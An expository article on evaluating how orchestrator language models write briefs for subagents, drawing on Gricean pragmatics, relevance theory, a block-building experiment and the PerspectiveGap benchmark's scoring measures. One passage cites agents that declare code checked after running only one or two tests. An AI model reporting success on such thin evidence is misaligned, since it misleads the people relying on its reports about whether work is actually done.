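# Measuring how well orchestrator models brief the subagents they spawn

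## What an orchestrator's brief is and how it can fail

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It searches the web, edits a file or runs code, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Everything it works from has to fit in its context window, which *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes as "the fixed amount of text a model can process at once". Long jobs fill the window with search results, file contents and abandoned attempts. According to *Building multi-agent systems*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a model's answers can also get worse as that material piles up.

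An orchestrator is a model that splits a task, starts other model sessions to do the parts, and combines their results. Each of those sessions is a subagent, which has its own context window and often runs the same model as the orchestrator. The brief is everything the orchestrator writes to a subagent when it hands over a task. The subagent usually has no access to the earlier conversation, so it may never get a fact that the brief leaves out.

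Some models delegate far more often than others. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave models 160 bookkeeping tasks and, in one version of the test, let them start subagents. In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task, which means writing about five briefs for an ordinary task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B started subagents in only 12 to 13% of their runs.

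### One delegation, step by step

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the main steps of one delegation by its web-research system. The user asks for the name of a motorway that fits seven clues, including an eastern Australian state, a northern section that opened in late 2025, and a lead builder that had earlier finished the first segment of a national rail line. The orchestrator sorts the clues and starts three subagents at once, one each for the motorway, the rail line and the project's former name. Each subagent gets a brief, searches and reads in its own context window, and ends with a report. All three reports point to the Coomera Connector in Queensland.

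The orchestrator then compares the reports with the clues and finds that the joint venture building the road is not the one that built the railway, although one company, Fulton Hogan, belongs to both. The orchestrator starts two more subagents, one to check that link and one to check who promised the funding, and answers the user after both have reported.

The orchestrator writes a brief, b, from its history so far, H. The subagent's run is a series of thoughts, actions and observations that starts with b and ends with a report, r, and H affects the run only through b. The orchestrator receives r without the steps that led to it. Information can therefore be lost both between H and b and between the run and r, but only the first loss concerns briefing.

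Lan and colleagues instruct their orchestrator to treat each subagent as a new collaborator and to explain the subtask, why it matters to the larger question, what the orchestrator has already established, what remains uncertain and which leads it has ruled out. The brief they print for the Fulton Hogan check does not follow all of these instructions. It contains three questions about the two joint ventures, five suggested searches and a request for findings on who led each venture. It omits the user's question and the reason leadership matters, though the subagent still answered the three questions.

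So a list of recommended ingredients can include more than a particular subagent needs. It can also omit something the subagent needs, as the refund example below shows. A subagent's need set is the set of facts and constraints it needs to do its part correctly, where a constraint is a requirement or prohibition on its work.

### What else reaches a subagent

What the orchestrator has to write depends on both the need set and what else is in the subagent's context window, which rarely contains only the brief.

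SearchSwarm calls the brief "the sole channel through which a subagent receives context", but each subagent also starts with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that is the same for every task. It requires the subagent to cross-check sources, cite evidence for every important conclusion and admit gaps. The orchestrator can leave these instructions out of the brief, but it has to include anything specific to the task. The delegation tool has two text fields, one for the brief and one for a short statement of the goal, and the subagent receives only the brief. The goal field is used only to label the report when it comes back, so the subagent never sees a fact that the orchestrator puts only in that field.

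Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passes much more. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page on the subject, listed the following for an ordinary subagent in July 2026:

- a system prompt for that type of subagent
- the brief
- the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which users keep standing rules, and related memory files
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository
- the full text of any "skills" (reusable instructions) that the subagent's definition names
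- in some sessions, a list of other agents it can write to

A brief can safely omit a rule such as "never change the database tables" if the user has put it in CLAUDE.md and the subagent reads that file. But two built-in types of subagent, Explore and Plan, skip CLAUDE.md to save time and money. For these, Anthropic advises users to restate any rule the subagent must follow, such as one to ignore a directory. The same brief can therefore be complete for one type of subagent and defective for another. A fork, which is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, needs little more than an instruction.

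Other systems fall in between. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a delegation as four choices (instruction, context, tools and model) and write that the subagent conditions only on the instruction and the context. But their appendix shows that on two of their three benchmarks, the template also includes the user's original question, so the subagent there still sees any condition in the question that the orchestrator leaves out. The subagents that Lu and colleagues used to write computer-checked proofs cannot see the orchestrator's conversation, but they and the orchestrator share a store of notes. The orchestrator can also attach selected notes to a task, such as a list of statements that earlier work had shown to be false.

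Some constraints don't have to be written in the brief. For example, Claude Code can withhold the file-editing tools from a subagent, which largely prevents it from editing files even if the brief doesn't forbid it. The orchestrator can also fill a gap in the brief by sending a correction to a subagent that is already running.

A brief has to contain every item in the need set that other channels don't deliver. A scorer who ignores those channels will mark down an orchestrator for sensibly leaving out what the subagent gets elsewhere. A scorer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a standing file reached a subagent that never loads it.

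### Four elements of a task description

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's engineering post about Claude's research feature, gives the best-known advice on what a brief should contain. According to the post, each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. Anthropic settled on this after very short briefs led subagents to misread tasks and repeat one another's searches.

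The objective states what the subagent should find or make. The output format matters because the orchestrator will see only the subagent's report. Guidance on tools and sources prevents hopeless searches; Anthropic's example is an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Boundaries separate one subagent's part from another's, which is hard for a subagent to infer when it cannot see the other briefs.

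This is a sensible template but a weak measure, because it shows what kinds of information a brief contains but not whether the right facts are included. A brief can have all four elements and still omit a crucial prohibition.

### Briefing and its neighbours

Discussions of delegation often combine four questions: whether to delegate, to whom, what to tell the subagent, and how well it then works. Lan and colleagues, for example, use "delegation intelligence" for the ability to split a task, decide when and what to hand over, and use the results. A model could score well on that ability while writing mediocre briefs.

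Whether to delegate depends partly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it would use. Anthropic's developer guide says that a multi-agent system typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent does for an equivalent task, and recommends starting with one agent. Benchek and colleagues found no match between how often a model started subagents and how much it gained from the version of the test that allowed them. Choosing the subagent is a separate decision. Ruan and colleagues let their orchestrator pick a model and a set of tools for each subtask, and if the model it picks is too weak for the job, the subtask will fail even with an excellent brief.

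The hardest problem is telling a poor brief from poor work by the subagent, because the final result can look the same. Anthropic's guide describes agents assigned to check code that declare success after running one or two tests and seeing them pass. The subagent is at fault if the brief told it to run the full set of tests, but much of the blame belongs to the orchestrator if the brief only asked it to make sure the code works.

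One way to separate them is to run the same subagent twice, once with the orchestrator's full context and once with only the brief. The difference in success rate is the briefing gap. Ruan and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical research questions for AI assistants. Based on their scores by difficulty level, the subagent answered 46 questions correctly when the orchestrator selected the context, 42 when it inherited all of the context, and 42 when it got a bare instruction. (The averages they print, 96%, 84% and 86%, do not quite match those scores.) A difference of four questions out of 50 is weak evidence, but it suggests that a well-chosen brief may do better than the full context, so the full-context score should not be treated as an upper limit.

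### An example with ten items

An invented example illustrates the possible faults. The owner of an online shop asks an orchestrator to let staff refund part of an order. The orchestrator decides to use two subagents, a coder to write the feature and a reviewer to check it. By then it has gathered ten items from the conversation and the shop's files. The subagents can't get any of these items through another channel, so each brief has to include the whole need set.

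| | Item | Kind | Coder needs it | Reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund code is in refunds.py | Fact | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The program stores money as whole cents | Fact | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Refunds on one order must never exceed what the customer paid | Constraint | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Nobody may change the database tables | Constraint | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | The payment provider's cancel function always returns the whole payment | Fact | Yes | No |
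| 6 | Tests must use the provider's test account, never the live one | Constraint | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | The reviewer must run the complete test suite before approving | Constraint | No | Yes |
| 8 | The reviewer must report faults and leave the code as it is | Constraint | No | Yes |
| 9 | The owner has seen a sketch of the design and likes it | Fact | No | No |
| 10 | A large client, Hartwell, has threatened to leave unless refunds work by Friday | Fact | No | No |

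A record like this, made before anyone scores a brief, is an answer key. Writing one takes judgement. The reviewer's column follows Anthropic's guide, which says that a checking agent needs the finished work, clear criteria and the tools to test it, but not the history of how it was done. But the guide also says that a code reviewer without that history is at a disadvantage. If the reviewer here also had to judge whether the coder chose a sensible method, item 5 would belong in its need set.

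A good brief to the coder might run as follows.

> Add partial refunds to the shop's payment program, so that staff can return any part of what a customer paid. The refund code is in refunds.py, and the program stores money as whole cents. The total refunded on an order must never exceed what the customer paid. Do not change the database tables. The payment provider's cancel function always returns the whole payment, so it can't be used for partial refunds. Run tests only on the provider's test account, never on the live one. Write the feature and its tests; another agent will review them. When you finish, list the files you changed and include the test results.

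It contains items 1 to 6, leaves out the other four, and has all of Anthropic's elements. Compare the next one.

> Staff at the shop need to be able to refund part of an order. Please build this in refunds.py. The program stores money as whole cents, and the refunds on an order must never total more than the customer paid. The provider's cancel function can only refund whole payments, so find another way. Do not change the database tables. Test your work thoroughly. Another agent will handle the review. Send back a list of the files you changed and the test results.

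This is an omission, because the brief lacks item 6 of the need set. Three constraints apply to the coder (3, 4 and 6), so the brief's omitted-constraint rate is one third. The brief still has an objective, an output format, some guidance on tools and a boundary, and a reader without the table would probably find nothing wrong with it. The coder may now test thoroughly on the live account and send real money to real customers. That would be a hand-off loss, a failure in which the orchestrator had the needed item but didn't include it in any brief to the subagent. If the owner had never mentioned the live account, the failure would have occurred before the hand-off. The same is true when an item has already dropped out of the orchestrator's own context window. In the system that Lu and colleagues built, for example, summaries replace the older parts of a long conversation, and a detail can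 be lost before the orchestrator writes any brief.

The reviewer's brief can go wrong in the opposite direction.

> Review the new partial-refund feature in refunds.py. The program stores money as whole cents. Refunds on one order must never exceed what the customer paid, and the coder was not allowed to change the database tables. Before you approve, run the full test suite on the payment provider's test account, never the live one. Report any faults, but don't change the code. Reply "approve" or "reject", with reasons. The owner has seen a sketch of the design and likes it. The feature is for Hartwell, a large client that has threatened to leave unless refunds work by Friday.

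This brief contains everything the reviewer needs, but its last two sentences are leakage, meaning material outside the reviewer's need set. They are short, but they give the reviewer two reasons to approve that are unrelated to whether the code works, and they put a client's private dispute into a session that has no use for it. Leakage is not always this harmful. Item 5 would also count as leakage in this brief, but it would probably do no harm beyond adding a line of text.

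The last brief, again to the coder, mentions every item it should.

> Add partial refunds to the shop's payment program, so that staff can return any part of what a customer paid. The refund code is in refunds.py, and the program stores money as whole cents. Total refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid. Avoid changing the database tables where you can. The payment provider's cancel function always returns the whole payment, so it can't be used for partial refunds. For tests, the provider's test account is usually better than the live one. Write the feature and its tests; another agent will review them. When you finish, list the files you changed and include the test results.

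The fault here is softening, in which the brief still mentions a constraint but no longer makes it binding. Items 4 and 6 have both been softened. A check that only looks for the topics "database tables" and "test account" will find both and report an omitted-constraint rate of zero. Yet a coder that adds a column to a table to make the job easier has broken no rule in its brief. The reviewer, whose brief has item 4 at full strength, should catch that change and send the work back. But the reviewer can do nothing about a test on the live account, because the money will have left before the review begins.

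## Theories of what a speaker should tell a listener

An answer key like the one for the refund example depends on someone's judgement about what each subagent needs. Philosophers and linguists have long studied the general question of what a speaker should tell a listener who knows less. This work is part of pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Most of the theories are about conversation between people, and some parts apply to briefs better than others.

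### Grice's four maxims

People who talk to each other are usually trying to achieve something together, as Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation*. Grice's cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under it come four groups of rules, which Grice called maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
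- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which means brief, orderly and free of obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice wrote his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and noted that they need broadening to cover talk that directs what other people do. A brief directs what a subagent does, but the maxims still fit it fairly well.

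Quantity covers two of the faults in the refund example. The coder's brief contains too little because it omits item 6 (use only the provider's test account), and the reviewer's brief contains too much because it includes the lines about Hartwell. Grice was less sure that giving too much information is a fault, since it might only waste time. But hearers may assume that the speaker had a reason for adding it. A reviewer that reads about a client's Friday deadline could take it as a hint to approve.

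Grice noted that the maxim of relation may rule out such surplus anyway. Relevance also changes with the stage of the work. Someone mixing a cake has no use for an oven cloth yet, although it will be useful later. Item 7, which requires the full test suite before approval, is similarly relevant to the job but not to the coder's part of it.

Item 3, "Refunds on one order must never exceed what the customer paid," illustrates a problem of manner because it could limit either each refund or the total. Two $60 refunds on a $100 order would be allowed under the first reading but not the second. The good brief to the coder removes the ambiguity with the words "total refunded", but the reviewer's brief keeps the ambiguous wording, and a reviewer that takes the first reading will approve faulty code.

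False statements break the maxim of quality, and they are a fault that omission and leakage don't cover. If the program stores money in cents but the brief said whole dollars, the coder might enter a five-dollar refund as 5, and the customer would get five cents. An orchestrator also breaks the maxim when it presents a guess as fact, even if the guess turns out to be right. Softening is partly a breach of quality too, because "Avoid changing the database tables where you can" misreports what the owner said.

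Grice was mainly interested in what listeners work out when a speaker openly breaks a maxim. In one example, a tutor writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the tutor could have said more and that the occasion called for it, and so concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. Grice contrasts such open breaches with quiet ones, which are liable to mislead.

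An omission from a brief is normally a breach that the subagent doesn't notice, since it can't see what other information the orchestrator had. The subagent may even draw the wrong conclusion from the omission. A coding subagent that assumes its brief is cooperative has some reason to think that no rule about the live account exists, because a helpful orchestrator would have mentioned one. Softening a rule is worse for the same reason. If the orchestrator writes that the test account is "usually better", a reader who expects the brief to be as informative as necessary will infer that the live account is allowed.

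### Common ground, and the missing reply

How much a speaker has to say depends on what the speaker and listener already share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people hold mutually. People add to it in two steps. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and answers only after Alan says yes. The process ends when both believe the understanding is good enough for the purpose at hand.

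A brief usually lacks the second step, in which the listener shows how they understood the message. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight features, such as whether the two people can see each other and whether a message arrives as its sender produces it. Face-to-face conversation has six of the eight. Letters and email have only two: the recipient can reread the message, and the sender can revise it before sending. A brief is much like a letter in this respect. The orchestrator often has no evidence of how the subagent understood the task until the final report, when the work is already done.

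Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation minimise their combined effort, so a speaker can offer a rough phrase and let the listener ask about it. Asking takes more effort in a medium where it is hard to change speakers, so people do more within a single turn. A good brief therefore has to include some things that a good speaker in conversation would leave out until asked. Models may be poorly prepared to write such a brief. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists habits that earlier research found harmful when people work with AI, including overlong replies and leaving the person to do most of the work of reaching an understanding.

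### Relevance as effect against effort

Grice admitted to finding relevance very hard to define. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, drop the maxims and build their whole account on it. Information is more relevant to someone the more worthwhile conclusions it leads to, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. In their example, Mary dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and phones her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully give any of these answers:

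- We are serving meat.
- We are serving chicken.
- Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46.

The second answer is better than the first because Mary can conclude more from it. It is also better than the third, which leads to the same conclusions but makes Mary do arithmetic to reach them.

The coder's brief could go wrong in both ways. "Be careful with the payment provider" is sound advice, but the coder can't conclude from it that the live account is forbidden. A link to a forty-page payments policy that includes the rule would lead a patient reader to the right conclusion, but with much more effort. One plain sentence about the test account would be better than either. Wilson and Sperber only go as far as comparisons like these, because they doubt that anyone can measure all aspects of effect and effort in numbers.

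They also argue that listeners try the easiest interpretation first and stop when one seems relevant enough. An easy interpretation of "Test your work thoroughly" is to run many tests, and a reader who settles on it has no reason to wonder which account to use. This is a theory of human minds, though, and language models may not read the same way.

### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model puts numbers on the trade-off between informing a listener and saving words. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, present it as a way to make intuitions about such reasoning quantitative. The model starts from an imaginary literal listener, who takes each utterance at face value. A speaker who wants to convey the state of affairs s then chooses the utterance u with probability

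P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L(s | u) − C(u)])

L(s | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to s after hearing u, and C(u) is the cost of the utterance. The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to one.

A Stanford linguistics handout gives an example in which one character wears glasses, another wears glasses and a hat, and the speaker wants to pick out the one with the hat. "Hat" identifies that character with certainty, while "glasses" leaves a 50% chance. If α is 1 and both words have a cost of 0, the speaker says "hat" two times out of three. The handout sets the cost of "hat" at 6 and that of "glasses" at 0, which gives them weights of about 0.0025 and 0.5, so the speaker says "glasses" more than 99% of the time. An orchestrator that penalized words too heavily would similarly write "test your work thoroughly"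 when it had a specific prohibition to pass on.

But this speaker aims only for the listener to believe the right thing. In the formula, a correct belief counts the same whether it prevents a disaster or has no bearing on the listener's task.

### The value of telling one more item

A brief exists to get work done, so it makes sense to judge each item by what the subagent does after reading it. The optimal answer models that Benz and Stevens (2018) review in *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics* have this form: the best answer is the one that leads the listener to the best action. On this decision-theoretic reading, an item is relevant if telling it changes what the subagent does for the better. For a brief b and an item i,

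value of i = expected success with b and i − expected success with b alone

As an invented example, suppose the coder succeeds in 90% of runs when its brief is complete. If omitting item 6 leads it to test on the live account in 30% of those successful runs, success falls to 63%, so item 6 has a value of 0.90 − 0.63 = 0.27. Item 9, the owner's liking for the sketch, doesn't affect what the coder does, so its value is zero. The reviewer succeeds when it reaches the right verdict. If it does so in 85% of runs without the lines about Hartwell and 80% with them, those lines have a value of −0.05. The definition therefore distinguishes harmful leakage, which has a negative value, from leakage that only takes up space, which has a value of zero.

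An item's value depends on what else the subagent has. If the coder's tools can reach only the test account, item 6 has no value. If a brief contains both "use only the test account" and "never use the live account", deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so each has a value of zero, even though the two together have a value of 0.27. So the values of separate items don't add up to the value of a brief.

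The success rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose that, without item 6, a more careful coder would touch the live account in only one run in 100. Adding item 6 would then raise the success rate by at most about one percentage point. But if a live test sends out $20,000 on average, those dozen words would save up to $200 per run. Expected loss is therefore a better measure than expected success when failures are rare but expensive.

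The orchestrator can't calculate any of this exactly when it writes. Grice wrote that "information, like money, is often given without the giver's knowing" what the recipient will do with it. Item 5, which says the cancel function always returns the whole payment, helps only if the coder would have thought of using that function. The item's expected value is an average over the routes the coder might take, and a scorer could estimate it by running the subagent many times with and without the item.

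### A building game with divided information

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a game to test whether the maxims predict what happens when one model instructs another. Three directors each see one side of a three-layer block structure on a 3 × 3 base, and a builder has to reproduce it without seeing those views. In each of 20 turns, every director writes an instruction, and the builder chooses one, then places a block, removes a block or asks for clarification. In some versions, the builder also has a tool that estimates how far each instruction would advance the structure.

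People who play this game talk constantly. In one transcript, the builder asks seven questions in half a minute before removing a single block.

The models were bad at passing on information. A lone builder with all three views got 92 to 93% of the structure in place. When directors had to instruct the builder, it got 40 to 46% in place, even though every player could see all the views. GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest model in this comparison, did no better than the older GPT-5.4-mini.

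Many games began with part of the structure already built, so the lone builder added 62 to 64 percentage points and the teams added 10 to 16. The lone builder also received three legal moves from the true goal structure each turn. Some of the gap may come from that help rather than the need to communicate.

Progress fell again when each director could see only its own side. With the tool and no special instructions, teams made up entirely of GPT-4.1-mini gained 5.8 points, down from 10.1, and teams of GPT-5.4-mini gained 6.5, down from 16.1. Only the second drop is clearly larger than the margin of error. Without the tool, the gains were 1.4 and 3.6 points.

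VanderHoeven and colleagues also prompted the builder to ask itself Gricean questions, such as which director was most informative and whether anything was false or unclear. This raised the GPT-4.1-mini teams from 5.8 to 8.7 points, a borderline significant difference. With GPT-5.4-mini directors and the same builder, the questions made little difference (7.9 points without them and 8.4 with them). VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that GPT-5.4-mini writes instructions that even a literal reader can follow, which would mean that a better speaker can partly make up for a weaker listener.

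### What the experiment found for each maxim

The paper links the maxims to results through a theorem. It calls an instruction actionable if acting on it agrees with the speaker's private information. The theorem is that an instruction is fully actionable if and only if it is fully cooperative, in other words if it satisfies all four maxims. In simplified notation, let U be the set of propositions that an instruction conveys, D the set that follows from the speaker's private information, and W the set already true on the board. The conditions are

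(1) every member of U is in D, and U ⊈ W

(2) |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D ∖ W)| = 1

Equation 1 covers quality (everything conveyed is true to what the speaker knows) and relation (at least some of it is new). Equation 2 covers quantity and manner. Its numerator counts the true propositions conveyed, and its denominator counts everything conveyed plus everything the speaker still has to tell. VanderHoeven and colleagues predict that breaches of quality or relation will make moves fail, while breaches of quantity or manner will lead to legal but wrong moves. A more capable listener should be able to compensate only for breaches of quantity or manner.

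The clearest support comes from the maxim of relation, which directors broke when they gave an instruction even though their side was already complete. When GPT-4.1-mini followed such an instruction, its moves succeeded 48% of the time, against 73% when it followed another director. GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger builder, also did worse with such instructions, succeeding 65% of the time against 82%.

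To measure quality, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each instruction described a block, its size and its layer correctly. Moves succeeded more often when more of these details were correct, but the judgments were unreliable. For one trained director, GPT-4.1-mini accepted 90% of the layer references in a sample, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 49%.

VanderHoeven and colleagues tested quantity by measuring the length of the instruction. Longer messages from an untrained Qwen3.5-9B director were associated with more failures, but across all directors, length barely correlated with the correctness of the moves. Length is a poor measure of quantity because a long instruction can still omit a fact the listener needs. VanderHoeven and colleagues accept that short instructions fail because of what they omit, rather than their brevity, but they did not count omissions.

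For manner, VanderHoeven and colleagues looked at turns in which a director gave two instructions at once. They compared moves where the builder acted on one of the two with moves where it followed a different director, and found a negligible difference. Two clear instructions are not very ambiguous, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a constraint with two possible meanings. The researchers rank the maxims by how much damage a breach does, with quality first, then relation, quantity and manner. That order may reflect the four measures as much as the maxims themselves.

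### Fitting the theorem to a brief

The theorem's first condition is stated inconsistently. In prose, it requires an instruction to assert at least one proposition that is both true and new. The formula is stricter and requires every proposition to be true. A brief that conveys two true, new propositions and one false one therefore passes the prose version but fails the formula. Neither version is much use for scoring a ten-item brief. The prose version would pass a brief with nine false items, and the formula doesn't distinguish one minor error from ten serious ones.

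The two equations also overlap. Equation 2 can equal 1 only if the speaker conveys nothing outside D and omits nothing they still have to tell, so it implies equation 1 whenever the speaker has anything left to tell. In the proof, "padding" means conveying something outside D, which is the definition of a breach of quality. The formulas therefore don't really support the neat division between moves that fail and moves that are merely wrong. They also can't detect surplus that is true, because the speaker's own knowledge never counts as padding.

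The most serious difficulty for briefing is that the speaker must convey all of D ∖ W, everything it privately knows that the world does not yet show. A director facing an empty board would have to describe all nine positions on its side at once. If each position counts as one proposition, a perfectly good instruction about one small block scores 1/9. The proof subtracts what the director said in earlier turns, but this doesn't change the score of the first instruction. A brief is often the only instruction, so an orchestrator would have to pass on its whole history.

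A small change makes the ratio more useful. It is this reference's own adaptation, and VanderHoeven and colleagues do not propose it. Let N be the subagent's need set, apart from anything that reaches it through other channels, and put N in place of both D and D ∖ W:

adapted score = |U ∩ N| / |U ∪ N|

If the subagent needs a, b, c and d, and the brief conveys a, b, c and x, then three items are in both sets and five are in at least one, so the score is 3/5. The missing d and the surplus x each lower it. In the refund example, the orchestrator knows all ten items and the subagents start with none of them, which gives these scores:

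| Brief | Original ratio | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|
| Good brief to the coder (items 1 to 6) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Brief to the coder without item 6 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Brief to the coder with all ten items | 10/10 = 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Brief to the reviewer with items 9 and 10 added | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

The original ratio is highest for the brief that passes on everything, and the adapted score is highest for the good brief. The softened brief's score depends on how the scorer counts. A scorer who only looks for topics will give it 6/6. If a softened constraint counts as a different proposition from the binding one, the brief contains four of the needed items, omits two and adds two surplus ones, so it scores 4/8.

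The adapted score still gives every item the same weight, so it ranks the brief that may lead the subagent to send out real money (0.83) above the reviewer's brief with two needless sentences (0.78). Separate scores for coverage and leakage would at least show which fault a brief has, and weighting the items by their value would show how much the fault matters.

### Judging briefs by the maxims

An approach that takes less work is to show a text to a model and ask whether it follows each maxim. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 1.1 million model replies to questions from Reddit. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the question and the reply. Two people checked samples of 150 of its verdicts. They accepted 94% and 92% of the verdicts on quality, 71% and 82% on quantity, 71% and 84% on manner, and only 51% and 73% on relation. The high figures for quality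 don't show that the judge can detect factual errors, because it assessed whether a reply seemed genuine and reliable, not whether it was correct.

A judge given only a brief can still find real faults, such as two possible readings of item 3, two conflicting instructions, or a mention of "the design we discussed" that refers to a conversation the subagent was never given. It might well flag the lines about Hartwell.

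A judge that reads only the brief can't detect an omission in the same way. For example, orchestrators at two shops might both send the coder's brief without item 6. In one shop, the owner told the orchestrator never to test on the live account. In the other, the provider has no live account yet and the subject never came up. Only the first brief has a serious omission, but the two are identical, so the judge has to treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. It could guess from general knowledge that payment code ought to have a rule about test accounts, but it would then suspect an omission in both.

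A judge can spot omissions when it has something to compare the text with. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, gave GPT-4 a summary of the maxims and asked it to help a person collect gems in a grid of doors and keys. They treated incomplete instructions as breaches of quantity, invalid ones as breaches of quality, irrelevant ones as breaches of relation and ambiguous ones as breaches of manner. If the person mentioned one blue key and the task required two, GPT-4 could notice because it had the map and knew the goal. Only five of the 55 test instructions were incomplete, so this is a small test of detecting omissions. A subagent has no comparable record of what its orchestrator knew. A judge that reads the orchestrator's history alongside the brief can identify what was left out, but it must also decide which of the missing items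 the subagent needed.

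## Benchmarks that check briefs against an answer key

The refund example came with a table of which agent needs which item. A researcher can write such tables for many invented projects, ask a model to brief the agents without seeing the tables, and count the mismatches between its briefs and the tables. *PerspectiveGap* (Youran Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this for 110 scenarios.

### What a scenario contains

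Each scenario describes a team of two to six agents and lists 7 to 13 passages of text, called fragments, in shuffled order. A fragment might be the project background, one agent's task, a scoring rule for reviewers or a reminder to report back. The model sees the team and the fragments but not the answer key, which follows a need-only rule that gives each agent exactly the fragments it needs to do its stated job. The model's instructions, which EvalScope's *PerspectiveGap Role Assignment* reproduces in part, include this rule: give each agent "only the information that agent needs to do its job".

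One fragment in every scenario is a distractor that no agent needs. It gives advice on writing prompts, such as using consistent tag names, which may help the model composing the prompts but is no use to an agent reviewing a patent. Bud Ecosystem's *Dataset Card for PerspectiveGap*, a copy of the original card, mentions only three distractor texts in the source files, so the same few recur across the benchmark.

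Models complete each scenario in two formats. In the assignment format, the model lists the fragment numbers each agent should receive. In the writing format, it writes the agents' prompts from the same fragments. If a model assigns the fragments correctly but writes faulty prompts, its failure is in writing the prompts, not in identifying what each agent needs.

*PerspectiveGap Prompt Writing*, a manual page for the model-testing toolkit EvalScope, gives a small scenario with seven fragments. A coder looks for vulnerabilities in blockchain software, and a reviewer judges whether each finding counts. Both need the fragment that introduces the contest and points to its rules. The coder also needs its task, a warning that the obvious bugs would have been fixed long ago, and an instruction to send each report to a fresh reviewer. The reviewer also needs its own task and a checklist, and the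 seventh fragment is a distractor.

The scenarios cover ten team structures and fields from litigation to drug discovery. Every structure has at least one loop in which one agent produces something and another criticises it. Youran Sun and colleagues favour loops because an agent can use a prompt written once for many rounds, which they call Prompt Economy. The test therefore covers standing instructions that a model writes before work begins. An orchestrator halfway through a long job must first find the relevant facts in its history, whereas here the whole task averages about 11,400 characters and the facts are already divided into pieces.

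### The theorist and the coder

In one scenario that the paper describes at length, five agents solve mathematical optimization problems. A theorist writes an analysis in a file called THEORY.md, and a coder writes a program and its results in SOLUTION.md. Each reads the other's file when revising its own work. Each also has a reviewer, and a dispatcher alternates between the theory side and the code side. The answer key covers twelve fragments.

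| Fragment | Agents that need it |
|---|---|
| f1 Problem context | Theorist, theory-reviewer, coder, code-reviewer |
| f2 Theorist's deliverable | Theorist |
| f3 Theory toolbox | Theorist, theory-reviewer |
| f4 Coder's deliverable | Coder |
| f5 How to write SOLUTION.md | Coder |
| f6 How to review the theory | Theory-reviewer |
| f7 How to review the code | Code-reviewer |
| f8 How reviewers give scores | Theory-reviewer, code-reviewer |
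| f9 How to dispatch | Dispatcher |
| f10 Theorist's workflow | Theorist |
| f11 Coder's workflow | Coder |
| f12 Reporting back | Theorist, theory-reviewer, coder, code-reviewer |

Most of this follows from the description of the team. Fragment f6 opens with an order to review THEORY.md, so giving it to the theorist would put the critic's instructions in the author's prompt. The dispatcher receives the reports, so it doesn't need f12.

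Other decisions are more debatable. The theory-reviewer gets the toolbox so that it can judge the analysis, but the code-reviewer doesn't get f5, the rule that the coder should keep SOLUTION.md lean. Without it, the code-reviewer could reasonably send the file back for more detail.

### Coverage, precision and leakage

The scoring counts placements, where a placement is one fragment in one agent's prompt. TP is the number of needed placements that the model made, FN the number of needed placements that it missed, and FP the number that it made outside the need sets. From these counts come five measures:

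- strict pass: 1 if FP and FN are both zero, otherwise 0
- net match: max(0, (TP − FP − FN) / (TP + FN))
- required coverage: TP / (TP + FN)
- boundary precision: TP / (TP + FP)
- overall leakage: the average FP per response

Distractor leakage is the part of overall leakage that comes from the distractor. Youran Sun and colleagues calculate coverage and precision by adding up the counts from all responses before dividing. For the other measures, they score each response and then average the scores. They report leakage as a percentage, which can exceed 100%. A figure of 217.9% means an average of 2.18 leaks per response.

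Suppose a scenario has 10 needed placements, and a model makes 9 of them and adds one that nobody needs. Coverage and precision are both 9/10 = 90%, net match is (9 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.7, and strict pass is 0.

Coverage alone is easy to game. In the theorist scenario, a model that copied all 13 fragments, including a distractor, to all five agents would make 65 placements and cover all 20 needed ones. But its precision would be 20/65 = 31%, and its net match would be zero.

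None of these measures separates a missing prohibition from a missing piece of background. The omitted-constraint rate does so by applying the coverage formula to constraints alone:

omitted-constraint rate = 1 − TP_c / (TP_c + FN_c)

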